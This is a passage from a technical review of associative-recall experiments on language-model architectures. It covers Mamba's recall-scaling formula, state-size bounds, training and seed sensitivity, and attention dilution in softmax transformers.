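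Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, had already varied the number of pairs and the sequence length separately. They presented a new version of the LSTM, the recurrent network that struggled with recall in 2014. Its main addition was a matrix memory. Their first, easy test increased pairs and length together, from 4 pairs in 64 tokens to 16 pairs in 256. H3, Hyena and the fourth version of RWKV failed at small widths, as they had for Arora and colleagues. Mamba, the fifth and sixth versions of RWKV, and the xLSTM models with a matrix memory solved every setting at every width, so MQAR's original settings were too easy for the best fixed-state models within a few months of its release.

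The researchers then tested these models on every combination of three lengths (756, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens) and three loads (48, 96 and 256 pairs). Length had little effect. The two RWKV versions lost a little accuracy as the input grew, and xLSTM showed no clear decline. Load mattered more for every fixed-state model, and the models differed most at 256 pairs.

In a third test, the researchers lengthened the sequences from the 2,048 tokens used in training to as many as 8,192, without adding pairs. Mamba and xLSTM did as well as before, and the RWKV models did slightly worse. But the extra tokens were filler that is easy to ignore, as in Larson's experiment.

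Memory doesn't entirely explain even the effect of load. In some settings with 256 pairs, RWKV-6 didn't learn the task at all, and RWKV-5 seemed to do better overall. A model whose memory is too small should still get some pairs right, so one that learns nothing has more likely failed in training. A better learning rate or a longer run might have changed its score.

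## A formula for Mamba's recall rate

Experiments with MQAR show which models fail at which loads, but they don't predict how accurate a model of an untested size would be. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) derived a formula that predicts this for Mamba. They first worked out how a simplified Mamba performs associative recall, then calculated how much noise this method produces and how often the noise leads to a wrong answer.

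### The circuit in a simplified Mamba

In a full Mamba layer, old entries in the memory fade at rates that depend on the input, and the results pass through gates and other nonlinear functions. Koren and colleagues removed all of this, leaving a short convolution followed by linear attention, with the same additive memory that Schlag and colleagues had tested in 2021.

The formula depends on two sizes. The width D is the length of a token's embedding. The state dimension N is the length of the keys and queries that the memory uses, and it is usually smaller than D. The simplified model handles the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 C as follows:

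1. The model makes two copies of each embedding, and the convolution delays one of them by one position. The position of the 6 then holds both C and 6.
2. A matrix compresses the delayed copy from D numbers to N, which gives the key for C. The same matrix compresses the current token at each position to make a query.
3. The model multiplies the embedding of 6 by the key for C. This gives a table of D by N numbers, which the model adds to its state.
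4. At the final C, the model multiplies the state by the query for C. The result is close to the embedding of 6. The model compares it with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and the best match is its answer.

If D and N were both as large as the vocabulary, each token could have its own dimension and recall would be perfect. But for 50,000 tokens, the state would need at least 2.5 billion numbers. The state can be much smaller because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. By the 1984 Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the number of dimensions that keeps all overlaps below a given size grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Going from 1,024 tokens to 50,000 requires 56% more dimensions.

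Koren and colleagues compare this to hashing. A hash function turns an item into a short code, and a hash table uses the code to store the item and find it again. In Mamba, the compression produces the code and the state acts as the table, but each pair is spread over the whole state and overlaps with the others.

An earlier solution, which *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (2025) derived mathematically, compresses the values but gives every possible key its own column of the state. It therefore needs an N as large as the number of possible keys. In Koren and colleagues' experiments, a one-layer Mamba with an N of only 32 solved MQAR with 512 possible keys, so it must have compressed the keys as well.

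### Looking for the circuit in trained models

Two models with this circuit can have completely different weights, because a model can rotate its embeddings and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing any answer. Reading the matrices individually therefore wouldn't reveal the circuit, so the researchers multiplied them together and examined only their combined effect on tokens. In the trained linear model, the model compared the query with the token before each stored one, and its output depended only on the stored token. All other combinations were close to zero, as the circuit requires.

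They examined the state in a similar way. After the model has read the pairs, its state looks like random numbers. Multiplying the state by the model's output matrices on one side and its query matrices on the other expands it into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The pairs from the input appear in this table as large numbers. In the example, there would be one where the column for C meets the row for 6.

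The trained models also improved on the basic circuit. The convolution ties every token to the one before it, so in the example the model would also store B under 4 and C under 3. With random embeddings, these useless pairs add noise. The trained models placed keys and values in perpendicular parts of the space, so a query picks up nothing from the useless pairs.

To find which parts of Mamba the task needs, the researchers removed them one at a time from a one-layer model and tested it on 16 pairs with a vocabulary of 128. The model still scored 100% without fading, gates or the nonlinear function after the convolution. It also scored 100% when the convolution covered two tokens instead of four. Without the convolution, accuracy fell to 6%, about one in 16. The state still contained the values from the sequence, but the model could only guess which one belonged to the query.

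This last result was inevitable in such a small model, because without fading or a convolution the state is a sum over single tokens and is the same no matter which value follows which key. Full Mamba has other ways to register the order of tokens. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how much full Mamba's recall depends on the convolution, because the results change once learning rates are tuned.

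*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* provides some evidence of the same circuit in a Mamba trained on text. It looked at sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The convolutions in layer 39 shifted names one position forward, and that layer's state stored the names linearly.

### From noise to accuracy

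Suppose all embeddings and compressed keys have length 1 and point in random directions. The dot product of two different embeddings then has mean zero and variance 1/D. For two different keys, the variance is 1/N. With N = D = 32, the typical magnitude of either dot product is about 0.18.

When the model reads its memory, the right token gets a score of about 1. Every other token should get 0, but noise from two sources changes its score:

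- **The other pairs.** Each one contributes the overlap of its key with the query, multiplied by the overlap of its value with the wrong token. This product has a variance of 1/(ND). The contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so F pairs add up to a variance of about F/(ND).
- **The right value.** It comes back at full strength, and its embedding overlaps slightly with that of the wrong token. This adds a variance of 1/D.

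The total variance is therefore

σ² = F/(ND) + 1/D = (F + N)/(ND)

The right token has to beat the highest of the V − 1 wrong scores, where V is the vocabulary size. If a normal distribution generates these scores, the highest is roughly √(2 ln V) standard deviations above zero, where ln is the natural logarithm. The right token's own score also varies around 1 by about σ. The probability that it wins is

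p = Φ( √( ND / (aF + N) ) − √(2 ln V) )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, so it is 50% at 0, about 84% at 1 and about 16% at −1. The constant a is 1 for a single query.

For example, with 16 pairs, a vocabulary of 1,024 and N = D = 32, the variance is 48/1,024, so σ is about 0.217. The square root of 2 ln 1,024 is 3.72, and multiplying it by σ gives the best wrong token a score of about 0.81. The right token averages 1, which is 0.895 standard deviations higher, so the predicted recall rate is Φ(0.895), or about 81%.

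| N and D | Pairs | Vocabulary | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 1,024 | 19% |
| 32 | 16 | 1,024 | 81% |
| 64 | 16 | 1,024 | Nearly 100% |
| 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 61% |
| 32 | 16 | 50,000 | 49% |

Accuracy rises steeply with the dimensions and falls more slowly with vocabulary size. Multiplying the vocabulary size by 49 lowers accuracy about as much as increasing the number of pairs from 16 to 43.

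In the worked example, the right value's resemblance to other tokens contributes 32/1,024 to the noise variance, twice the 16/1,024 that comes from other pairs. In a small model with few pairs, many errors may therefore come from similar token embeddings and have little to do with load.

For MQAR, a is about 5/4 because Koren and colleagues' version of the task puts random padding between the queries. In that part of the sequence, about a quarter of neighbouring token pairs happen to look like a key followed by a value, and the model stores them too. An average query therefore competes with about 1.25F pairs instead of F, which lowers the recall rate in the example from 81% to 76%. With neutral padding, a should stay close to 1.

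The percentages are approximate, partly because √(2 ln V) is accurate only for extremely large vocabularies. For 1,024 random draws, it gives a highest value of 3.72 standard deviations, but the actual average is about 3.25. Using 3.25 would raise the 81% to about 91%. The trained models still came close to the curve based on 3.72, so another simplification probably offsets this one.

### Why the limit depends on the product

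In the 2021 test, linear attention began to fail when the number of pairs reached the key dimension. In Koren and colleagues' formula, accuracy depends mostly on the product of N and D, which is far larger than the key dimension. The results differ because the tests define a right answer differently. Schlag and colleagues required the memory to reproduce the value vector, so all the noise in that vector counted as error. In the Mamba experiments, the right token only has to score highest. Each token's score depends only on the returned vector's component in that token's direction, which contains about 1/D of the noise energy.

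For example, with N = D = 64 and 64 pairs, the returned vector contains about as much noise as signal. That much noise would be a failure in the 2021 test, but the formula gives 97% accuracy with a vocabulary of 1,024. Even with 128 pairs, twice the key dimension, it gives 81%.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that a d-by-d matrix can store roughly d² pairs, up to logarithmic factors, if the embeddings are random and may overlap. With perpendicular embeddings, it can store only d. Overlap causes interference, but it also lets the matrix store more pairs than it has key dimensions.

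*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* gives the exact limit for a related problem, in which a matrix must match each of n random keys to its own value among the same n candidates. As the dimensions grow, some matrix can match every pair correctly if d² is above 2n ln n, and none can if it is below. The calculation resembles that of Koren and colleagues. The noise has a standard deviation of √n/d, and the largest of n noisy scores is √(2 ln n) times that. For d = 64, the limit is about 350 pairs.

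However, finding the best matrix requires seeing all the pairs at once, while the simplified Mamba just adds each pair as it reads it. The same study proves that this plain sum gets every pair right if d² > 8n ln n, which would allow only about 110 pairs at d = 64. The sum already answers a typical query correctly when d² is near the 2n ln n limit, and the larger state is needed only to eliminate the last few errors. Capacity again differs greatly depending on whether accuracy is measured per query or per sequence.

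Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same 2n ln n limit with methods from statistical physics. They also explain how the best matrix outperforms the plain sum. In the plain sum, the correct scores are high on average but vary widely, so some fall below a competing score. The best matrix raises each correct score just above its highest competitor. Trained memories stored more pairs than the limit predicts, because the limit is exact only at infinite size and real models are still far from that.

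The product of N and D determines the Mamba formula's predicted accuracy only when there are many more pairs than N. With 16 pairs, the formula predicts 97% accuracy for N = 16 and D = 64 but 81% for N = D = 32, even though the product is the same. A larger width D makes the right value's embedding less similar to those of other tokens, which a larger N can't do.

### The smallest state that could work

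Koren and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the state of any fixed-state model. The argument extends Arora and colleagues' proof with Alice and Bob from single bits to a whole vocabulary. A state from which the model can recall F random values, each one of V/2 possible tokens, must contain F·log₂(V/2) bits of information. A state of S numbers with b bits each holds at most bS bits, so if the model makes errors at a rate of δ,

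bS ≥ (1 − δ) F log₂(V/2) − 1

The bound doesn't depend on how a model updates its state, so it also applies to full Mamba. A one-layer Mamba in these experiments has a state of 2ND numbers, so ND must grow at least in proportion to F·log V, which is the growth rate in the accuracy formula. The state of any other fixed-state design must also grow at least this fast.

It could still need a much smaller state. For 16 pairs, 1,024 tokens and 99% accuracy, the bound is about 142 bits. The model with N = D = 32 has a state of 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits each. That is over 200 times the bound, but its predicted accuracy is only 81%. The bound in Zhou's paper is similarly loose. For a small two-layer model with a vocabulary of 32, it allows 18,724 pairs, although only 32 keys are possible.

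Guaranteeing recall for every possible input takes a much larger model than achieving high accuracy on random inputs, because in the worst case all the noise adds up instead of partly cancelling. With 16 pairs and 1,024 tokens, Koren and colleagues' conditions for such a guarantee require N and D of about 2,900 each, which is more than it would take to give every token its own dimension. For random inputs, 64 is enough for nearly 100% accuracy.

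### Testing the formula

The researchers trained models on grids of 500 to 1,000 combinations of dimensions, with new sequences at every training step so the models couldn't memorise them. When they plotted accuracy against √(ND/(aF + N)), models with very different dimensions fell on nearly the same curve. The curve's position also matched the formula, with a = 1 for single-query recall and a = 5/4 for MQAR. They also built models by hand with random embeddings. These models can't ignore the useless pairs that the convolution creates, so the theory gives them a = 2 for a single query and a = 3 for MQAR, which means they should do worse than trained models. But their accuracy across the grid was close to that of the trained linear model.

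A larger test used N = 75 and D = 150, vocabularies of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and sequences of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Each sequence had a quarter as many pairs as tokens, so loads ranged from 250 to 1,000 pairs. Accuracy fell faster than the formula predicts as the vocabulary grew. Measured in standard deviations, the decline was 1.18 to 1.56 times as steep as predicted, depending on the sequence length. Fitting the formula to a small vocabulary is therefore likely to overestimate accuracy on a realistic one.

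Other work also suggests that state size matters. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) made a linear-attention model's state 16 times larger with only 8% more non-embedding parameters, and the model stored roughly 16 times as many pairs. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* reports a similar rule for linear attention: storing each pair takes about 32 numbers in the state with 8,192 tokens and 36 with 32,768.

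Adding layers to the simplified Mamba had the same effect as enlarging its state dimension, N. Each layer receives the original tokens as well as the output of the layers below, so it can perform recall separately and add its result to theirs. Koren and colleagues proved that L layers with state dimension N can do as well as one layer with state dimension LN. In the experiments, one layer with N = 12, two with N = 6, three with N = 4 and four with N = 3 all scored about 38% on MQAR.

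Adding layers also helped in a way that enlarging the state didn't. In one experiment, each key appeared several times with different values, and the correct answer was the latest value. A single layer did no better than guessing among that key's values, because its memory adds new values to old ones. With more layers and the same total state, the models learned in training to apply the delta rule, with one layer looking up the old value and the next writing the correction.

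The last tests used Mamba-2, a later version that divides each layer into parallel parts called heads. Its standard layout splits the values among the heads but shares the keys and queries, and it recalled as well as a single head. Two other layouts gave all heads the same compressed value. With M heads, this reduces the effective width from D to D/M, and accuracy fell as predicted. In the example with N = D = 32 and 16 pairs, two heads would lower accuracy from 81% to 32%. Giving each head its own keys and queries improved recall but required more parameters. In full Mamba-2 language models, both layouts with a shared value had higher perplexity than the standard one, which matches part of this pattern.

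### Full Mamba and the best of several runs

Full Mamba models also followed a curve of the predicted shape, but only after the researchers adjusted the constant a to fit the results. For MQAR they chose about 5/8, half the value for the simplified model. With N = D = 32 and 16 pairs, this raises the predicted accuracy from 76% to 89%. The full model therefore recalls somewhat better than the simplified one, but the theory doesn't explain the size of the difference. The same constant worked across several vocabulary sizes and loads, which would be unlikely if the formula had the wrong shape.

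The reported accuracies are also the best of several training runs from different random starting points, three for each simplified model and five for each full model. Koren and colleagues kept the highest score because they wanted to know whether a model of a given size can solve the task at all, and a failed run doesn't show that it can't. In one grid for which they published every run, the boundary between success and failure was in about the same place in all five runs, apart from isolated failures. So the formula predicts what a model can do when training goes well, and a single run may score far below that even if the state is large enough.

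### What happens in pretrained models

Koren and colleagues derived the formula only for the simplified, linear model. They report that its agreement with full Mamba is an empirical finding, and they haven't extended it to xLSTM, RWKV or DeltaNet. They also say it is not yet known whether the formula carries over directly from artificial tasks to language modelling.

The researchers did run one zero-shot test on Mamba-2 models trained on text, with 370 million, 780 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each prompt listed random pairs of an eight-letter key and a five-digit number, then repeated one of the keys. For each number of pairs, they used 30 random lists with 32 queries each. Accuracy fell at every model size as the lists grew, and the largest model did best.

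That agrees with the formula only broadly. The keys are random strings that a tokenizer usually splits into several tokens, so a model has to link whole groups of tokens, and there is no obvious value of V to use in the formula. Longer lists also make longer prompts, so the test doesn't separate load from length. Larger models in this family have larger states, so if state size were the main limit, the three smaller models should have ranked by size, but they did not do so consistently.

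## When failed training looks like a capacity limit

A low recall score doesn't show whether a model's memory is too small or training failed to find weights that use the memory well. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) investigated how much of the gap between transformers and fixed-state models comes from training. They used more than 3,000 training runs and about 20,000 hours of processor time.

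### A narrow range of learning rates

The researchers used MQAR with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and four levels of difficulty: 4 pairs in 64 tokens, 8 in 128, 16 in 256 and 64 in 512. They trained six main designs, including softmax attention, Mamba and Hyena, with one or two layers and widths from 64 to 2,048. For each combination of design, width and length, they tried a range of learning rates and reported the result from the best one, averaged over three random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights.

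Two-layer attention solved the task across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly at a few, and a coarse sweep like that of Arora and colleagues could miss those few. With a finer sweep, two-layer Mamba solved long sequences at widths far below the sequence length. Hyena still did poorly at small widths, so poor tuning doesn't fully explain why gated convolutions need more width.

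Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the two families differ mainly in how easily they train and much less in what they can represent. This is well supported for Mamba at these loads, but results at 64 pairs provide little evidence about loads in the hundreds.

Fading memory is the suspected reason Mamba is hard to train. Training depends on measuring how an early token affected a later error, and fading weakens that connection at every step. DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule without fading, tolerated about as wide a range of learning rates as attention did.

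Transformers can also fail because the learning rate is too high. In *Voltic* (2026), seven models scored above 99.8% on MQAR with 16 and 64 pairs, while a transformer trained with the same settings failed. The transformer solved the task at a lower learning rate.

Tuning even changes which parts of a model seem to matter. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* tested very small models on 32 pairs. At a shared learning rate, adding a short convolution raised a delta-rule model's accuracy from 52% to 98%. With the best learning rate for each version, the model scored 87% without the convolution and nearly 100% with it. A small version of Mamba-2 never exceeded 17% without its convolution at any learning rate. But a larger one-layer Mamba still scored 98% after Okpekpe and Orvieto removed its convolution, so it remains unsettled how much Mamba needs one.

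### Width, depth and one-layer transformers

The fixed-state models benefited most from extra width, while the attention models benefited most from a second layer. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that width also helped Mamba more than depth when they trained it to copy whole strings. With 12 layers of width 1,024 and 80 million parameters, Mamba scored 0%. Doubling the number of layers increased its size to 150 million parameters and its score to 16%. Widening the original 12 layers to 1,408 also gave 150 million parameters, but raised the score to 100%. Comparing designs at equal parameter counts can therefore be misleading if the extra parameters go into the wrong dimension.

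One-layer transformers failed MQAR at every width up to 2,048, getting an average of one pair right per sequence. The researchers take this as a possible sign of limited memory, but a model that only guesses among the values in the sequence would also average one.

Here the model failed because a single attention layer can't both tie values to keys and match the query, not because of a small memory or a bad learning rate. Adding a short convolution, which can do the tying, raised accuracy from 2% to 99%. Applying the convolution only to the keys was enough, but applying it only to the queries didn't help. Applying it only to the values also gave 99%, which is harder to explain if the convolution looks only backwards.

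### Runs that differ only in their seed

Even with a fixed design and learning rate, one run may succeed and the next fail completely. In *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention*, Amin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a design that keeps several summaries of the past, so its memory grows slowly with the input. Their baseline's average accuracy across seeds was 35.1% with 4 pairs, 35.8% with 8 and 34.8% with 16, while its best seed exceeded 99% each time. Since the average barely changed when the number of pairs quadrupled, the number of pairs is unlikely to have kept it low.

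Amin and colleagues say that these averages cover five seeds, but the numbers fit three seeds better. One run at 99% and two at 3% would average 35%. With five seeds, one success would give an average of about 22%, and two would give about 41%. Their result for 32 pairs, a mean of 2.9% with a best seed of 99.3%, is impossible with five seeds, because the best run alone would bring the mean to almost 20%. They also report a mean of 60.9% for this setting from another set of seeds.

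Their improved version still failed sometimes. In a test of three sizes with 11 seeds each, 27 of the 33 runs scored above 96% and the other six scored about 3%.

Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *State Space Attention*, found similar failures in transformers with 19 million parameters. They hid statements such as "VAR abc = 41" in short children's stories and asked the model for the value of one variable. The task had four versions with three seeds each, for a total of twelve cases, and a case counted as solved at 99% accuracy. The best of 24 training recipes solved six cases, and no recipe solved all three seeds of any version.

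These transformers had the whole text available, so they hadn't lost the answer. In a check with eight queries on each of eight passages, a successful model got all 64 right. One failed model gave the same answer to every query about a passage and got 8 right. It had learned to produce a value from the passage but not to use the query. Training first on 998 million characters of ordinary stories instead of 73 million raised the number of solved cases from six to twelve, with the same model size and retrieval training.

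Sometimes nobody finds out why training failed. Larson trained transformers in 11 configurations with three seeds each, using up to 44.6 million parameters and 60,000 steps. All 33 runs stayed near chance on 32 pairs, although much smaller transformers have solved MQAR with more pairs. Larson therefore did not claim that the small fixed-state model, which scored 99.95%, uses memory more efficiently than attention.

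### How load lengthens training

Recall often appears suddenly after a long period of training without progress. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The emergence of sparse attention*. An untrained transformer spreads its attention almost evenly, so in a sequence of T tokens the right one gets only about 1/T of the weight and has little effect on training. Once the model begins to use that token, it attends to it more, which speeds up further learning. If a researcher stops the run before this speedup, the model looks as if it can't recall anything.

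In their four-layer transformers, the number of steps needed to reach 5% accuracy grew roughly as

steps ≈ 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary therefore makes training take about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it take almost five times as long. The researchers suggest that the number of pairs matters so much because the model has to learn two attention patterns together, one for tying and one for matching.

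Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in transformers with 1.3 to 5 million parameters. The median number of training steps before recall appeared was about 766 × K^2.58 in one codebase and 667 × K^2.12 in another, where K is the number of pairs. Doubling the number of pairs multiplied the steps by about six in the first codebase and four in the second. The second exponent is less certain because only two runs succeeded with 8 pairs, and leaving those runs out lowers it to 1.7.

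By the first formula, 4 pairs take about 27,000 steps and 8 pairs about 164,000. An experimenter who stopped every run at 50,000 steps would usually see recall with 4 pairs and none with 8, and might mistakenly report a capacity between the two. Larson's single run with 48 pairs scored near chance, but it had only a quarter of the training steps used for 32 pairs, so Larson didn't call the result a capacity limit.

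Ravulapalli and Chadha calculate both medians only from runs that succeeded, which makes learning look faster than it is. Suppose ten runs would succeed after 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 100,000 steps. Their median would be 55,000 steps. If the experimenter stops every run at 50,000 steps, only five succeed, and the median of those five is 30,000.

This selection can also change the exponent. If nearly all runs succeed at low loads and few do at high loads, the high-load medians are too low by a larger factor, so the fitted curve is too shallow. If the experimenter allows many more steps at high loads, the curve can instead be too steep. Correcting this bias requires the share of runs that succeeded and the number of steps allowed at each load.

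The formulas also depend on the training recipe. Liu reran a version of Zucchet and colleagues' task with 32 pairs in *Sparse attention 6* (January 2026). With a smaller embedding and a learning rate of 0.01, recall appeared in under 1,000 steps, compared with about 100,000 in the original experiment. Liu used 64 tokens instead of 256, but by the formula above that should make learning only about three times as fast, so most of the difference probably comes from the model and training settings.

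### Better starting weights and repeated data

Changing a model's starting weights can reveal unused capacity. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, started Mamba with weights that made it behave like linear attention. Its memory barely faded, and queries tended to match keys from similar tokens. On MQAR, a two-layer Mamba-2 with the usual starting weights failed on sequences of about 900 tokens, but with the new weights it learned sequences of 1,800 tokens or more.

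They also varied the state size while training Mamba-2 to copy strings. With the new starting weights, a state dimension of 32 did about as well as 512 with the usual ones. As the state size increased, the length of string the models could copy grew steadily with the new starting weights but hardly at all with the usual ones. Someone who tried only the usual starting weights might have concluded that state size doesn't matter.

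Pretraining on text helped about as much. Trockman and colleagues found that some layers of a Mamba model had developed a similar structure during pretraining. A small model trained from scratch may therefore fail at a load that a pretrained model of the same design could learn to handle.

Repetition in the training data also makes recall appear sooner. Zucchet and colleagues found that models learned up to four times as fast when the queried pair was repeated within a sequence, and up to twice as fast when two particular tokens were queried more often across sequences. They measured both effects on test sequences without repetition. But too much repetition hurt. If the queried key always appears several times, a model can answer with the most frequent value and never learn to match keys.

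The order of training examples can have an even larger effect. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a model trained to retrieve one of 4 pairs after a long stretch of distractors scored 2.1%, about chance. The same architecture reached 100% when training varied the distance between the pairs and the query. Over ten seeds, the number of successful runs rose from one to seven. At 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the distance increased on a fixed schedule, but all six succeeded when it increased only while the model remained accurate.

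### Best run, mean and success rate

When runs either succeed or fail completely, the choice of summary can decide what an experiment appears to show.

| Score | What it measures | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best seed | The highest accuracy of any run | Can a model of this size do the task at all? |
| Mean | Average accuracy over all runs | How accurate will a new run be on average? |
| Success rate | The share of runs above a chosen accuracy | How reliably does this training recipe work? |

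The best seed is the most useful of the three for judging capacity, because one run at 99% proves that suitable weights exist, even if every other run fails. Koren and colleagues kept the best of several seeds for this reason, and *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* reports the best result from a sweep of learning rates for each model. But the best score tends to rise with the number of attempts, so a fair comparison between designs gives each one the same number. If one run in three succeeds, three runs have a 70% chance of at least one success and five have an 87% chance.

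A mean accuracy of 35% across three runs could come from every run recalling about a third of the pairs, which would suggest that the model's memory is too small. It could also come from one perfect run and two failures, which would suggest that the training recipe is unreliable. Publishing every run's score would show which happened.

Success rates describe such all-or-nothing results better, but they need many runs. One success in five runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 72% for the true rate. Ravulapalli and Chadha also found that success rates varied across 24 seeds about nine times as much as chance would produce if every seed were equally good. They recommend comparing designs on the same seeds, so that one doesn't look better just because it was given better seeds.

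A low best score is weaker evidence about a model's capacity than a high one, because another learning rate, starting point or training schedule might raise it. The case for a real capacity limit is stronger if accuracy falls gradually as pairs are added, better training doesn't remove the decline, and with a larger state the decline starts at a higher number of pairs.

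## What makes softmax transformers fail at recall

Softmax attention keeps every earlier token, so extra pairs can't overfill its memory. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), softmax attention averaged at least 99.9% in every recall setting, while plain linear attention did badly with 16 and 24 pairs even at its best state size. This leaves very few softmax failures to study, so an experimenter who wants more has to make queries harder to match to their keys.

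### How extra pairs dilute attention

Suppose the right key scores higher than each of n − 1 other keys by a margin m. The softmax formula then gives

weight of the right key = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−m))

To get 0.9 of the attention weight when there are n pairs, the right key's pre-softmax score must exceed the others by ln(9(n − 1)), assuming the others are equal. This margin is about 4.9 for 16 pairs and 10.5 for 4,096, and it grows by about 0.7 each time the number of pairs doubles. If a model learned a margin of 4.9 on 16 pairs and kept it at 4,096, the right key would get only 3% of the weight.

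An attention weight of 3% on the right key may be enough for a right answer. The 4,095 other values share the remaining 97%, so each gets about 0.02%, and their contributions mostly cancel. Suppose the value embeddings are random, with a width of 64 and 4,096 possible values, and the model reads its answer directly from the attention output. By the kind of noise calculation that Koren and colleagues used for Mamba, the right token would score about three standard deviations above its strongest competitor. At a weight of 1%, it would score highest only a little more than half the time. Dilution therefore causes few errors until it is severe, provided the lost weight is spread evenly. It does more harm if that weight falls on a few wrong keys.

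Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that dilution is unavoidable once the input is long enough. With a finite vocabulary, the token embeddings lie in a bounded region. Every layer maps one bounded region to another, because attention only takes weighted averages and the other operations are continuous. The attention scores are therefore bounded too. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, no token in an input of n tokens can get a weight above e^δ/n, which approaches zero as the input grows.

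How long the input has to be depends on δ, so the proof doesn't give a specific length. The researchers measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, as it read a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap averaged 5.7 across the attention heads and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. Over 4,096 positions, a head with the average gap could put at most about 7% of its weight on one token, while the head with the largest gap could put more than 99% on one. Recall may need only a few heads with large gaps, so the average doesn't show whether the model can retrieve a pair.

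They also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Sharpening the attention weights at test time helped only slightly, raising the last two accuracies to 57.7% and 14.0%. One reason is that in large sets a wrong item sometimes has the highest score, and sharpening then gives that item even more weight. This task also gets harder in a way that associative recall doesn't, because the largest items in a bigger set tend to be closer together, while a recall query still has exactly one identical key.

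### Recall on inputs longer than in training

In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) tested how dilution affects recall. They trained four-layer transformers on 64-token inputs, using a version of MQAR in which keys and values span several tokens, then tested them on inputs up to 1,024 times as long. They compared softmax with three alternatives. One multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the input length. The other two are sparse, meaning they give a weight of exactly zero to any token that scores below a threshold. One of the sparse methods also adapts the scaling of the scores to the input.

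| Attention | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.5% | 97.8% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Softmax with scaled scores | 99.6% | 98.3% | 90.6% | 26.7% |
| Sparse, fixed scaling | 99.2% | 92.7% | 66.8% | 9.3% |
| Sparse, adaptive scaling | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 95.3% |

The models differed only in how they turned scores into weights, so the results are good evidence that dilution causes much of softmax's decline. But sparsity alone didn't solve the problem, since the sparse model with fixed scaling did worse than softmax at 16,384 tokens.

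Vasylenko and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 420 million parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the softmax model's score fell from 99.4% at that length to 11.4% at 8,192 tokens, while the adaptive sparse model scored 99.8% at 8,192. The test had only one statement to retrieve, so filler alone can cause this failure.

These results also depended on how the models represented position. Half of the attention heads lowered a token's score in proportion to its distance, and the other half had no position information. Other position encodings did worse with every kind of attention. A standard transformer may therefore fail on very long inputs because of its position encoding as well as dilution. Either could explain the decline that Nakanishi found when lengthening the input without adding distinct keys.

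### Exact matching with 4,096 pairs

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) removes dilution. Every key and query is a list of 64 entries, each +1 or −1. A query retrieves the value from the latest earlier position whose key matches it in all 64 places, and every other position gets zero weight. Ordinary training can't adjust such a model directly, because a small change in its parameters usually changes no match. Brösamle therefore began training with a softer form of attention and gradually hardened it into exact matching.

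The models had two layers, a width of 64 and one head. Each input listed n key-value pairs and then all n keys in random order. There were 4,096 possible keys and 4,096 possible values, so the largest test used every key.

After training on only 8 pairs, the exact-match models scored 99.58% to 99.73% on 4,096 pairs across three seeds. Training was sensitive to the learning-rate schedule, and with a different one the three seeds scored 97.34%, 0.05% and 99.33%.

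The softmax transformers were also nearly perfect on 4,096 pairs, but Brösamle trained them differently, on 2 pairs, then 4, then 8, and so on up to 4,096, and tested each number of pairs with the model from that stage. The experiment shows that a tiny softmax transformer can handle 4,096 pairs, but not how far it would extrapolate from training on 8.

Gated DeltaNet was trained on the same curriculum, and its accuracy fell once the number of pairs became too large for its state. Each layer's state was a 64 by 128 matrix, or 131,072 bits at 16 bits per number, while 4,096 pairs need only 49,152 bits by Zhou's count. Two other learning rates didn't improve its recall at high loads, so interference is the most likely limit.

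Without the curriculum, none of three softmax transformer runs trained on 4 pairs learned the task within 100,000 steps, although the same architecture can recall 4,096 pairs.

### Where the attention goes

In the first layer of these softmax models, the position of each value should attend to the key just before it. With 4,096 pairs, the three models put 51%, 59% and 100% of their attention weight on that key. In the second layer, the queries put 93%, 84% and 69% of their weight on the right value. The models made almost no errors, even though up to half of the weight in a layer went to wrong tokens. This fits the noise calculation above, in which a few percent of the weight was enough.

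To put 69% of the weight on one of roughly 10,000 earlier positions, a head needs an average margin of about 10. The models had therefore learned far larger margins than 16 pairs require. That may be why the curriculum mattered, since a model trained only on short lists would gain little from such a large margin.

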